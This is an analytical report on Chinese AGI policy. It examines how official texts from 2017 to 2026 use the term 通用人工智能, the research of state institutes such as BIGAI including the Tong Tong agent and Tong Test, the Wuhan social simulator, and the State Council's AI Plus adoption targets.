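Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, advises people who want to know whether China takes AGI seriously to decide first what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. After that, the disagreement comes down to questions of fact:

- What do central officials mean by 通用人工智能 when they use it?
- How much public money goes to research aimed at AGI, and how much to adoption? The Washington Times (2025) reports that even the spending on alternative routes is difficult to determine.
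- Do the state's AGI institutes work mainly on general intelligence, or on applications under an AGI label?
- Does data from everyday use of AI reach the laboratories that train general models, and does it improve those models at unrelated tasks?
- Did the companies that pursue AGI take that goal from the state or from their founders?
- As China obtains more chips, do they go into training frontier models or into running applications?

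## What Chinese policy documents say about AGI

China's central policy texts have used the term 通用人工智能 only a few times since 2017, in passages that do not define it. 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence", and 通用 means "general" or "suited to common use". Much of the dispute over what officials intend concerns these few passages.

| Date | Text | Is the term in it? | Key wording |
|---|---|---|---|
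| July 2017 | State Council's AI plan | Yes | One topic in a long research list |
| April 2023 | Politburo readout | Yes | 重视 ("attach importance to") its development |
| May 2023 | Beijing city measures | Yes, in the title | Support for compute, data and algorithms |
| April 2025 | Readout of Xi's study session on AI | No | 突出应用导向 (an emphasis on application) |
| August 2025 | AI Plus opinions | No | Targets for uptake |
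| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Yes | 探索 ("explore") development paths |
| March 2026 | Government work report | No | AI Plus and open-source models |

### A research topic in 2017

In its 2017 plan, the State Council listed eight areas for basic theory research. The entry on big data ends with what DigiChina's English translation calls "data-driven common AI data models and theories". "Common AI" translates 通用人工智能, so anyone who searches the English version for "general AI" will miss it. Paul Triolo, one of the four translators, rendered the same characters in the Five-Year Plan as "artificial general intelligence" in his March 2026 contribution to the DigiChina collection. By then, after ChatGPT's release, readers had reason to take the phrase to mean AGI, though it had once looked like a technical detail.

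The 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan is more ambitious in passages that do not mention general AI by name. It calls for combined human-machine systems whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", machine learning that generalises strongly, and computing models inspired by the brain. Its goals for 2030 include major breakthroughs in brain-inspired intelligence and a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, but it sets no date or target for general AI.

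The State Council's 2017 plan lists general intelligence as one topic among dozens and does not define it. That is too little to support CSET's claim, in a study of Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022, that China used the plan to announce an intent to create AGI. It also does not support Johnson's claim that the plan "first defined 'generalizable' intelligence as a research horizon". Heide's post for the research organisation GovAI, *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, is closer to the text in saying that the 2017 plan and later documents rarely mention general systems. CSET's claim is easier to defend if it rests on the whole plan, including the brain-inspired AI research that CSET's researchers regard as a route to AGI. But the State Council did not itself argue that this research might lead to AGI.

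### The Politburo's sentence and Beijing's measures

According to the readout of a Politburo meeting in late April 2023, China should attach importance to the development of general AI, create an environment for innovation, and attach importance to preventing risks (重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险). Heide notes that this was the first Politburo readout to promote general AI.

重视 ("attach importance to") is a cue to lower officials. It sets no task, deadline or budget, so their response is better evidence of how they understood it. Beijing's city government responded within weeks with measures to promote innovation in general AI and a plan for an industry partnership. It proposed to pool and subsidise computing capacity from Alibaba's cloud business and the Beijing Supercomputing Cloud Center. Teams building large models in the city would apparently have priority, and if Beijing ran short of capacity,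 it would draw on Tianjin and Hebei. A "data partnership" with nine initial members would supply training data.

Nearly all of these measures are what a city would do to help companies build models like the one behind ChatGPT. In 2023, Beijing's city officials largely used 通用人工智能 to mean "large models". But the city also wanted basic research on reasoning and AI agents, as well as other approaches to building general AI. This suggests it wanted more than a local chatbot industry, since that goal alone would have given it less reason to pay for alternatives to the technology that had just succeeded.

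Other local governments followed. In ChinaTalk's debate, the Believer says Anhui and Guangdong also pooled compute and data for large-model research, and that local roadmaps extended to brain-inspired AI and causal reasoning. Shanghai's April 2025 programme, which Johnson cites, listed branches of AGI research. Like Beijing's, these local documents combine immediate support for large models with a smaller amount of research on approaches beyond them.

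Heide concluded that policy had clearly shifted towards the kinds of technology that OpenAI and DeepMind were pursuing. The measures support that conclusion, but they are weaker evidence that Chinese officials had also adopted those companies' goal of building AGI, since a government can want large models to help its software industry.

### Two central texts of 2025 that leave the term out

On 25 April 2025, almost two years after the Politburo first used the term 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence), Xi led a Politburo study session on AI. It was the first on the subject since 2018, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The readout doesn't contain the term. Its headline includes 突出应用导向 ("emphasize application"), a phrase that people who doubt Beijing's interest in AGI often quote.

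The headline leaves out part of the session. In the Chinese readout, Xi also says that to gain an advantage in AI, China must make breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools (必须在基础理论、方法、工具等方面取得突破). He wants the country to concentrate on advanced chips and basic software, and to use the "new national system" of state mobilisation. He was therefore asking for frontier research as well as adoption, but this doesn't show that he expected AGI, because a government that never expected it would also want better theory and its own chips.

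Analysts disagree more directly about the State Council's AI Plus opinions of August 2025. Johnson ties them to AGI, while Chan and Gong Ke say they never mention it. Chan and Gong are right about the wording. The best-known target in the opinions, for the uptake of AI devices and agents, measures how many people and firms use AI. China could reach it with models no more general than those it had in 2025. The State Council did not set "applied AGI" as a goal, though Johnson may think that widespread agents amount to it.

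### Twelve characters in the Five-Year Plan

The term returned in March 2026, in the 15th Five-Year Plan. In the Chinese text, it appears in the second half of a sentence in a section on models and algorithms: 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for general AI". In the first half, the plan encourages innovation in multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), AI agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, in which many systems work together.

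The English translation of the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* speaks of "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", but the Chinese clause has no word for "actively". The addition matters because the verb is the best clue to how firmly the government has committed itself, and 探索 ("explore") is a mild verb that the Outline also uses for regulatory sandboxes and for giving schoolchildren spring and autumn breaks. For chips, machine tools and basic software, the Outline calls for "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) and "decisive breakthroughs" (决定性突破). For the basic theory and core technology of AI, it calls for faster breakthroughs.

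The plan also omits general AI from its list of future industries that should become new sources of growth. The list includes embodied AI and brain-computer interfaces, along with quantum technology, hydrogen and fusion energy, biomanufacturing and sixth-generation mobile networks. The plan does not connect embodied AI or brain-computer interfaces to general AI, but Hannas and Chang regard both as routes to AGI, so they could argue that the government is backing routes to AGI without mentioning it.

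In Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, Kendra Schaefer calls the clause the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. This is hard to reconcile with CSET's claim that China announced its intent to build AGI in 2017. Both plans use the same Chinese characters, so Schaefer can be right only if the term meant something less in 2017. That is plausible, because the 2017 phrase referred to models and theories within big data research, while the new clause is about developing general AI itself. Still, the State Council had already used the term in a major plan, and in 2026 it moved from a research list into a sentence of the country's main planning document.

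Schaefer suggests two reasons for the cautious verb, both consistent with the wording. Beijing may doubt that making today's models larger is the only way to more general AI, or it may not want to base national strategy on a disputed concept. The plural in the English translation "paths" does not show that China is backing several approaches, because Chinese nouns usually do not mark the plural and 路径 can equally mean one path. The four technologies earlier in the sentence are better evidence of a broad approach, though the drafters do not call them paths to general AI.

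The next sentence promotes 通用大模型, general-purpose large models, together with models for particular industries. Someone who prefers the modest translation can point out that 通用 here means "not limited to one industry", and that a reader would expect it to have the same sense two lines earlier. But the text treats the two things differently. General-purpose large models already exist and are to be developed and put to use, while China still has to find a way to general AI. If 通用人工智能 meant only a chatbot that can also write code, there would be no path left to explore. The clause therefore probably refers to something beyond the models of early 2026, although it doesn't indicate how far beyond.

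One section earlier, the document calls for studies on whether to build "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters for AI. This is a more concrete sign of ambition than the twelve characters, because such clusters would be more useful to a laboratory trying to build AGI. Their absence was one of the Skeptic's main arguments in ChinaTalk's debate. However, the document only calls for studies, and a large cluster could serve millions of users as well as train a frontier model.

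The premier's work report of the same month does not use the term AGI and focuses on AI Plus and open-source models. Later in 2026, Chongqing described research for its own AGI institute. This research goes beyond chatbots but does not require AI to match people at most cognitive tasks.

### How to translate 通用人工智能

Scientific writing offers some support for Hannas and Chang's view that Chinese authors use 通用人工智能 and "AGI" interchangeably. In the Chinese abstract of *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence*, Miao, Wang and colleagues (2024) gloss 通用人工智能 as "Artificial general intelligence, AGI". An interpreters' glossary, HKU's *artificial general intelligence (AGI) 通用人工智慧*, pairs the English term with a close variant of the Chinese one.

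This evidence shows that Chinese writers usually call AGI 通用人工智能, but it does not show that officials who use the term mean AGI.

CSET's translators used "general purpose AI" in their translation of an interview with Zhu Songchun, the head of BIGAI, in January 2025. In a note to CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, they explain that Chinese writers who use the Chinese term usually mean "a broadly capable form of AI", whereas AGI implies AI that resembles human cognition. They refer readers to a study by Hannas, Chang and two colleagues for a fuller discussion. However, CSET's study of scientific papers describes AGI itself as "broadly capable" AI, so CSET's translators and researchers differ over whether such AI is AGI.

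The translators' rule seems to fit this interview poorly. Zhu told the reporter, Yuan Yuan (2025), that general AI must be able to complete unlimited tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, decide according to its own values, and reason in a way that fits human logic. His test for it borrows from the developmental tests given to infants. This is very close to AI that resembles human cognition, so the translators may have picked the wrong term for Zhu, though they may be right about most Chinese writers.

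Zhu's idea of AGI also differs from the usual American one. In Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he calls Tong Tong, a simulated child who began by sorting toys and later learned household chores, the first AGI agent. A simulated child can't match adults at most cognitive tasks, so Zhu seems to define AGI by how an AI is built and how it learns, which would let a system qualify long before it is very capable. An official who has listened to him could sincerely support AGI while meaning something OpenAI would not recognise as AGI.

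Chan and Johanna Costigan think the term means something more modest in policy texts. In the DigiChina collection, Costigan says that "general" in the Five-Year Plan describes what the AI can be used for, while American definitions stress its likeness to human intelligence. She adds that the word "pathways" suggests a goal some years away. This weakens her translation, because Chinese companies already sell general-purpose models, so the goal must be something more.

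The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is also ambiguous. In 论通用人工智能之“通”, an article on the character 通 in the term, the philosopher Yan Hongxiu writes that generality can mean either freedom from the limits of specialised AI or similarity to human intelligence. Liu Yongmou, in 通用人工智能的复杂面孔, complains that the technical literature has no consistent definition or measure of AGI. Liu advises policymakers to examine the different ways people talk about AGI before they act.

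Heide cites the government-run *Economic Daily*, which quoted the Politburo's line and defined 通用人工智能 as AI "with universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". Universality could describe a 2023 product. Autonomy and creativity are higher bars, but the definition does not compare AI with people. Like Chongqing's description, its meaning lies between those of the two English translations.

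English versions can hide this ambiguity. In June 2023, The Star's *AI to drive China’s new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023) rendered the Politburo's line as "artificial general intelligence". Its readers would have concluded that China's leaders had endorsed AGI, while readers of a version that said "general-purpose AI" would have thought they had endorsed something like ChatGPT. Official translations don't reliably settle the matter either. According to CSET's translation manager, Xinhua's English version of the *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), the party text behind the Five-Year Plan, loses much of the nuance of the Chinese.

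"General AI" is the least misleading translation when the context does not make the meaning clear, because it keeps the ambiguity. The line in the 2023 Politburo readout does not itself favour either sense. The Five-Year Plan contrasts the term with general-purpose large models, which favours the more ambitious sense.

### The *People's Daily* article

ChinaTalk's Skeptic uses a 2023 *People's Daily* article to explain the Politburo's line. According to ChinaTalk, the article contrasts specialised AI with 通用人工智能 and describes the latter as still in its "early stages". The Skeptic concludes that the leadership was not thinking of AI that could outthink people, but the article could easily be used to support the other side as well.

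The same article also equates 通用人工智能 with "strong AI" that can generalise as people do, which is much closer to AGI. The Skeptic leaves this out. The Believer quotes Gao Wen's 2025 article on "strong" AI as evidence of ambition, and could have quoted this one too.

The two passages are compatible if the author thought of generality as a matter of degree. A model that can translate, summarise and write code is no longer specialised, so it would count as an early form of general AI. A system that generalises like a person would be the mature form. The author could then use the same term for existing models and for human-like AI.

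The words "early stages" support the Skeptic on timing, since an author who thought human-level AI was two years away would hardly have used them. But the Skeptic uses the article to settle what the term means, and it can't do that, because an official who learned the term from the article would have learned both senses. The article is equally weak evidence for the Believer, because a newspaper's explanation written some weeks later can't establish which sense the Politburo's members had in mind, or whether they had considered the difference.

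### What half a sentence can show

The clause in the Five-Year Plan shows that general AI has become an acceptable subject for national policy. Research institutes can now quote it when they apply for public money, and provincial officials can quote it when they want to fund such an institute. The clause is also evidence against the claim that Beijing has no interest in general AI.

The clause has no date, budget, responsible agency or measure of success, so readers can't tell from it how much the government cares about general AI. It is one of 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan, according to a count by Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics. Costigan thinks it is the closest the drafters came to mentioning AGI. By contrast, the plan gives detailed instructions on data, computing and industrial use, which makes general AI look like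 a minor part of its AI policy.

A short mention of AGI can still go with a large programme, because a plan for the whole economy gives few words to most kinds of research. The drafters also call for strategic programmes in AI and quantum science, major national research projects that look ahead to 2035, and new ways to fund ideas that most scientists doubt. Officials could pay for AGI research under any of these headings without using the term. But it is equally possible that an agency or a group of scientists lobbied for the clause and that no new money will follow.

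Johnson wrote in October 2025 that AGI had moved from an implicit objective to an explicit policy goal. The March 2026 plan names AGI explicitly, but it uses the verb "explore", which is weak for a policy goal. Official emphasis on AGI has not grown steadily since 2017. The Politburo promoted general AI in 2023, Xi's study session and the AI Plus opinions left it out in 2025, and the 2026 plan restored it but gave far more space to applying AI.

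Beijing's city government had already backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) for about six years when national planners wrote in the plan that China should explore paths to AGI.

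## What the state's AGI institutes do

BIGAI is the best-documented Chinese state institute that openly aims at AGI. Its founder, Zhu Songchun, a computer vision specialist who publishes as Song-Chun Zhu, returned to China in September 2020 after 28 years in the United States. According to BIGAI's 2026 brochure, it is a non-profit supported by the national science and education ministries and the Beijing city government. The science ministry also approved a state key laboratory for general AI, which BIGAI and Peking University set up in 2023 with Zhu as director.

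According to CSET, Zhu told high-level state bodies that the project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", China's Cold War nuclear and space programme. BIGAI first recruited about 30 leading scientists with degrees from American and British universities. It now also trains its own through special undergraduate classes at Peking and Tsinghua universities and a joint doctoral programme. The brochure does not list a budget or total staff number. In September 2025 the Guardian called the institute "lavishly funded", as quoted in the forum post *Guardian article on Song-Chun Zhu*.

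Central ministries were therefore supporting research explicitly aimed at AGI about three years before the Five-Year Plan mentioned it. This is good evidence that AGI is more than a company ambition in China, but weaker evidence that it is a priority, since many other fields also have state key laboratories.

### Small data, big tasks

Zhu helped start the data-driven approach that he now criticises. In 2005 he created what BIGAI calls the first large-scale annotated image dataset. He later concluded that data and particular machine-learning models were not enough, and his slogan became "small data, big tasks" (小数据，大任务). The idea is that an AI with values of its own and a grasp of cause and effect can learn many tasks from little data, as a growing child does. A language model, by contrast, learns from an enormous quantity of writing to predict the next piece of text, and usually acts when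 given an instruction.

*A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework* (He, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which Zhu co-wrote, describes an agent as a combination of a set of values (V), a set of skills (U) and a cognitive architecture (C) that chooses among them. Values include health and wealth, and skills include recognising a stove and predicting what somebody intends.

The agent first selects a value to increase and the skills that might help. It uses those skills to draw a "parse graph" of its surroundings, a network whose nodes are objects or people and whose links are relations, such as "the stove heats the pot". It then draws a second graph of the situation it would prefer. Its task is to get from the first graph to the second, and it looks for actions that will do this. With experience, its skills improve and its values widen from its own comfort to consideration for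 others and then to the good of a group.

Causal reasoning limits which actions the agent considers. *The Tong Test* (Peng, Han et al., 2024) gives the example of a hungry monkey. Hunger makes bananas the goal, but gravity prevents the monkey from jumping two metres to reach them, so it climbs the tree. A language model might suggest climbing because its training data includes text about monkeys. Zhu's team wants an AI that works out the answer from its values and what is physically possible.

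In this scheme, He and colleagues treat a trained neural network as one skill among many, so a language model could be a component of such an agent. The scheme can describe animals, infants and image classifiers, but only experiments can show whether an agent built on it will need less data.

### Testing Tong Tong

Tong Tong, the simulated child that BIGAI introduced in 2024, is the prototype. At an exhibition covered in the South China Morning Post's *World's first AI child unveiled in Beijing*, it straightened a crooked picture without being told to, and fetched a stool when the picture was too high. It also found a towel and wiped up spilled milk. It chose these tasks itself, based on a liking for tidiness that its developers had programmed. In *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, the abstract of an ICLR talk, Zhu calls the agent "self-conscious", a much stronger claim than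 tidying a simulated room can support.

The Tong Test is BIGAI's proposed measure of AGI. Peng and colleagues define a task as a pair, T = (φ_initial, φ_target). Each φ is a set of situations that share certain features:

φ = {s | f_i(s) = t_i, i = 1, …, k}

Here s is a situation, each f_i measures one feature of it, and t_i is the value that feature must have. If the task is to fill a cup, one feature is the amount of water in it. The cup must be empty at the start and full at the end, but it may stand anywhere in the room. The testers can generate as many tasks as they like by varying the objects, people and starting conditions, so it is hard for developers to train an AI for the test.

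The test gives an agent six scores, one for each of five abilities (vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning) and one for its values. Each is graded on five levels. To test values, the examiners give the agent no instructions. They might leave a cup at the edge of a table and see whether the agent moves it to safety.

BIGAI says in its brochure that Tong Tong has reached the level of a five- or six-year-old child and learns more efficiently than large models. BIGAI built the agent and designed the test, so these claims need outside confirmation. Ben Goertzel, a prominent AGI researcher, says in Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* that tests of this kind are useful for evaluating unfinished systems but are not definitive measurements.

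BIGAI has since made outside checks easier by releasing the code of a simulator with 115 indoor scenes and a virtual city, described in *TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested 17 outside models on eight kinds of household task, such as laying a table or packing luggage. Each model received pictures and a written description of the objects, and replied with commands to move about or pick things up. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 24.53 points out of 100. GPT-5 scored 69.06 at choosing gifts, but no model scored above 5 at working out what buttons do.

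Sun and colleagues conclude that such models are far from ready for everyday physical tasks. That was a reasonable conclusion about the models of 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. But the researchers list no household score for Tong Tong, so the experiment does not show that BIGAI's approach works better. They did not train the models for the simulator either, so unfamiliar commands may explain some of the low scores. They also use language models to control some of the simulator's characters, although Zhu founded BIGAI on the premise that such models could not lead to human-level AI.

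### Other laboratories and other routes

Most state laboratories are closer to the mainstream than BIGAI. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) described work at some 30 organisations, including companies, and found that most resources went to methods that need large amounts of data and compute, as they did elsewhere. Pengcheng Laboratory is government-funded, and its founding director is Gao Wen, according to The Wire China's *China's AI Industry*. In 2021 the laboratory worked with Baidu on a language model with 260 billion parameters.

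The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation worked with Huawei and a Wuhan institute to develop Zidong Taichu, a large model that handles several kinds of media. Johnson reports that the academy's Institute of Software opened an AGI centre in 2024, partly to study how large models work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory also does foundational research.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which is separate from BIGAI, works on several approaches to AGI. Its founder, Huang Tiejun, names three routes: large models trained on data, embodied models trained by trial and error, and emulation of the brain. He expects AGI to need all three, according to Hannas and colleagues. BAAI also brings companies together, as at its 2024 conference, where the heads of Zhipu, Moonshot AI and two other AI companies discussed the path to AGI. The Trump administration blacklisted the academy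 in 2025. The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) predicted that this would make international work on AI risks harder.

Zeng Yi of the Institute of Automation is building a general AI platform on spiking neural networks, a brain-inspired alternative to the networks used in language models. The artificial neurons in a language model pass numbers from layer to layer, while those in a spiking network send brief pulses whose timing carries information.

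Other researchers want to change how networks learn. Developers train language models by backpropagation, which traces an error back through the network and adjusts the connections that contributed to it. This takes a lot of computation. Xu Bo, who directs the Institute of Automation, and the neuroscientist Pu Muming suggest improving the method or replacing it, using rules closer to those in the brain. Under one such rule, a connection between two neurons grows stronger or weaker depending on the timing of their pulses.

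The label "brain-inspired" is loose. Hannas and colleagues noted in 2022 that some researchers reproduce processes measured in real brains, while others use the term because intelligence first came from brains. Almost any AI research qualifies in the second sense, so the number of brain-inspired projects is a poor measure of how much work departs from the mainstream.

Hybrids join people to machines. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and former vice-minister of science, wants to build a virtual brain and connect it to a biological one through a brain-computer interface. The person would contribute perception and the ability to learn to reason, and the machine storage and computing. Such a pair might outperform a person even if the machine could do very little alone, so progress on hybrids would not necessarily bring AGI closer.

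Embodied models learn by acting, which can be slow and difficult even in a simulation. In one of the TongSIM experiments, an agent trained by trial and error had to find and remove paper balls scattered through several rooms. It succeeded in 60% of trials, while people always succeeded. The agent often got stuck among furniture and had trouble finding its way from one room to another. In March 2026 BIGAI presented TongBrain (通脑) as a system for real robots. It combines perception, memory and planning with motor control.

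### The Wuhan project

In Wuhan, state scientists have tried to apply these ideas across a whole city. For their May 2025 study, Hannas and colleagues used Chinese press reports, government notices and the institutes' websites. They describe no visit to the city and no test of the systems, so much of what they report as finished is the developers' own account.

Two groups of institutions lead the project. In May 2021 the Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a general AI platform for the city's industry, science and commerce. In November 2022 Peking University led the creation of a second institute in the same zone to build a "large-scale social simulator", with Zhu as chief scientist.

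The simulator fills a three-dimensional virtual city with AI agents and combines data about individuals, groups and public services. Officials could use it to test policies before applying them to real people. Chen Shuo, who heads BIGAI's multi-agent laboratory, spoke in March 2025 of a virtual society of millions. Zhu says its uses include early warnings and monitoring population movements. Hannas and colleagues see a risk of political control, and find it hard to imagine an outcome compatible with Western ideas of free choice and expression.

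The table separates what the developers reported as working from what they or local media expected. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second.

| Part of the project | Reported as working | Planned or projected |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 400 petaflops at the Wuhan AI Computing Center in September 2024, up from 100 in 2021 | 30,000 petaflops across the city's centres in 2025 |
| Services to industry | 300 companies served and more than 200 AI applications by September 2024 | Expansion through Hubei province and then the country |
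| Zidong Taichu | Version 3.0, with a claimed 100 billion parameters | AGI |
| Social simulator | A "basic platform" by June 2024 and version 1.0 by October 2024 | Help in governing very large cities |

The AI Computing Center is small by the standards of frontier AI. If its 400-petaflop figure refers to the 16-bit calculations common in training, the center has about as much computing power as 400 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a tiny fraction of a large American cluster. The projection for the whole city looks doubtful, because the December 2024 newspaper report that Hannas and colleagues cite for it gives a figure of somewhat more than 10,000 petaflops for the entire province.

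The study is least convincing about the link between everyday use and AGI. Hannas and colleagues count companies, customers and applications, but they give no measurement showing that Zidong Taichu or the simulator became more capable because Wuhan used it. They also cite a January 2025 funding guide from the National Natural Science Foundation of China as confirmation of state backing for the simulator. The passage they quote describes a call for realistic simulations with many agents, but it doesn't mention Wuhan or this simulator. It does show that a central funding body treats such simulations as AGI research.

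BIGAI's brochure now lists an American think tank's attention to the social simulator among the project's milestones. Foreign interest does little to confirm a technical claim, especially when the analysts have relied on the developers' own announcements.

### What the institutes have produced

Few of these institutes' results rank with those of the leading AI laboratories. The model that Pengcheng Laboratory launched with the company Baidu in 2021 achieved the best scores of its time on 60 language tasks, according to Hannas and colleagues, but Baidu shares the credit and the model is now long out of date. In November 2024, the Wuhan Supercomputing Center came first and second in two categories of an international ranking of how fast computers search large networks of data, which does not measure the quality of the center's AI.

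BIGAI's strongest results are in robotics. Its brochure lists a best-paper award at the Conference on Robot Learning for a way of controlling force and position together, a leading score on questions about three-dimensional scenes, and a gold medal at a humanoid robot competition. The best-paper award is the most persuasive because outside researchers judged the work. All three results concern particular skills, and none tests whether an AI can transfer what it has learned to very different tasks.

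Industry has adopted some of BIGAI's products, though the figures are BIGAI's own. The brochure describes a learning service for 1.48 million users at China Telecom, lesson-planning software in more than 100 schools, health monitoring at a Beijing hospital, and software that uses sound to detect metal leaks at six aluminium plants. One spin-off has raised more than 1 billion yuan (about $140 million), and another, which makes AI for humanoid robots, has raised more than 100 million yuan. Customers and investors evidently find some of this work useful, but that doesn't show that the technology will lead to AGI.

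BIGAI's scientists publish research on general agents, while the institute and its spin-offs sell AI for particular jobs. One spin-off, a chip company, advertises a design suited to very large models. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* found a similar mix in Chinese papers up to 2022: mostly routine applications, but also a significant body of work on possible precursors of AGI.

### Insurance against a stall

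Large models receive most of the resources even in China, and BIGAI has chosen not to build the giant language models that American companies favour. A sceptic could therefore dismiss the alternative routes to AGI as small and far from the main path. On this view, the institutes are evidence of what some scientists persuaded officials to fund, but offer little indication of who will reach AGI.

Hannas and colleagues answer that variety is valuable in itself. If language models stopped improving, American companies would have trouble switching to other methods, while China would already have people and laboratories working on them. This could be sensible insurance for a government, even if each alternative will probably fail.

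Large models were still improving in December 2026, solving famous open problems in mathematics and finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Zhu had cited weak mathematical reasoning as one reason they could not lead to AGI, but that objection no longer holds. His complaint that they learn too little from the physical world is harder to dismiss, but developers can also train large models in simulations and on robots, which may fix the problem without BIGAI's approach.

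BIGAI's research could be useful even if large models keep improving, because an AI that learned well from small amounts of data would be especially valuable in a country short of advanced chips. In the January 2025 interview that CSET translated, Zhu complained that Americans present data, compute and chips as barriers other countries cannot overcome, and that this draws investment to the United States. A method that needed less data and compute would prove him right that these barriers can be overcome. To show that it has such a method, BIGAI would need to compare Tong Tong with recent large models on the same unfamiliar tasks, and count the data and compute each had used.

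The alternative approaches also depend partly on large models, which makes them weaker insurance. Huang wants to combine brain-inspired and embodied AI with large models, and BIGAI uses language models in its simulator, so some of this work would suffer if large models reached a limit. The alternatives look more like possible additions to large models than replacements for them. They are useful research, but a poor guarantee that China could reach AGI another way.

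Zhu now promotes AI Plus as well. *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (People's Daily Online, 30 October 2026) reported on an episode of a *People's Daily* programme that he hosted. He presented an AI assistant for residents of a Chongqing neighbourhood, software that adjusts the controls at an asphalt factory, and a weather-warning service used in more than 50 countries. Zhu called the Chongqing assistant an example of "social intelligence", a term he and his colleagues also use in their theory of AGI. His role shows that a leading AGI researcher can promote the adoption programme in party media without giving up his own goal. There is no evidence in this that the officials who run AI Plus share his theory, and People's Daily Online describes none of the three systems as a step towards AGI.

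## How the state spreads AI through the economy, and how far it has got

AI Plus, the programme that Zhu now promotes, rests on opinions that the State Council completed on 21 August 2025 and published five days later. They cover six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and international cooperation. The uses listed under these headings range from crop breeding and mobile networks to virtual teachers, help with medical diagnosis, checks on public tenders and AI companionship. Eight more sections deal with what such uses need, including better models, data, computing power and trained staff. The goals become vaguer the further ahead they lie:

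- **2027:** AI is part of all six areas, and uptake of new smart devices, agents and similar applications passes 70%.
- **2030:** Uptake passes 90%, and the "intelligent economy" is a major source of growth.
- **2035:** China has fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society".

### What the 70% and 90% measure

In the State Council's Chinese text, both percentages refer to 新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率, the uptake rate of new-generation smart devices, agents and other applications. CSET's English version omits "and other applications", but a summary by SESEC, which monitors Chinese standards for European standards bodies, includes it. The State Council's examples of smart devices are connected cars, phones and computers with built-in AI, robots, home appliances and wearables. An agent is software that carries out tasks with little supervision.

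The figures are therefore not shares of the economy, though reports sometimes present them that way. China could reach 90% without AI doing 90% of the country's work or producing 90% of its output. For example, someone who buys a phone with a built-in AI assistant might count towards the target while working exactly as before.

It is also unclear whether the percentages refer to people, households or firms. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment reports asking several people, some of them Chinese experts on law and policy, whether the targets apply to the six areas or to the whole economy. They gave different answers, and most said the text does not make it clear. USSC, an Australian research centre, also found no guidance on how officials would measure uptake.

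Sheehan calls the targets "wildly optimistic, borderline impossible", but he also says nobody can measure them, so officials can meet them by choosing an easy definition. In July 2026 an official of the NDRC, the economic planning agency, said AI's overall penetration rate in key industries had already passed 80%, according to 經濟通's *發改委：目前重點行業AI滲透率破80%，「十五五」強化模型、算力等關鍵技術攻關* (2026). The Hong Kong news service's report does not say which industries these are or what a firm must do to count. The figure is also for 渗透率 (penetration), while the target is for 普及率 (uptake), so the 80% does not show that China met its 2027 target early.

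### The tools

Sheehan describes policies like AI Plus as "call-and-response". The leadership announces a priority, and officials, companies and universities respond with projects of their own, hoping for promotion, subsidies or profit. The State Council can therefore leave most of the details to them. After the 2017 AI plan, for example, a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund, and a district police force in Beijing bought software to track people on camera.

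Sector plans supply some of them. CSET lists eight bodies behind the manufacturing plan, including the industry and education ministries and the regulator of state-owned firms. They completed the plan in December 2025 and posted it in January 2026. Having several bodies behind it is useful because each can pass the plan down to its own local departments. Another industry ministry plan calls for at least 50,000 firms to upgrade their factory networks by 2028, according to 經濟通's *工信部：到2028年推動5萬家企業實施新型工業網絡改造升級*. These networks have to be fast and reliable before AI can run on a production line.

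The government has more direct power over state-owned firms. Their regulator has published about 100 model uses of AI in 20 sectors for firms owned by the central government, according to Science and Technology Daily's *'AI+' Initiative Powers Intelligent Transformation*. At the steelmaker Baowu, AI manages a furnace from mixing the ingredients to removing the slag. This brings in tens of millions of yuan a year, a modest sum for one of the world's largest steel companies.

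State firms also open "scenarios", real workplaces where suppliers can test their products. By July 2026 the NDRC and other bodies had persuaded them to open more than 1,000. In October the NDRC published a first list of 136 landmark projects, one of which opens more than 2,800 mines for testing sensors, cloud software and driverless vehicles, 經濟通 reported. Such access may help a start-up more than a grant would, since it can seldom get into a working mine by itself.

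Pilot bases are an intermediate step between the laboratory and full use. The government has planned more than 30, in fields such as manufacturing, energy, transport and health care. Each is meant to pool computing power, models and data to solve problems that many firms in an industry share, so that a small factory does not have to start from nothing.

Public money supports AI use through purchases and vouchers. The State Council tells governments to use procurement to support AI, and Chongqing, in its 2025 action plan, tells city bureaus to buy more algorithm services and AI components for a shared platform. The city also wants to expand its compute vouchers and to try vouchers for data storage, network capacity and tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes).

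The opinions promote smart devices for consumers, but the consumption section offers no subsidy for buying them. In February 2026 Premier Li Qiang again called for more consumer spending on AI devices and services, according to 經濟通. Much of the spread of AI devices may come from people replacing old phones, since most new models are likely to have some AI built in.

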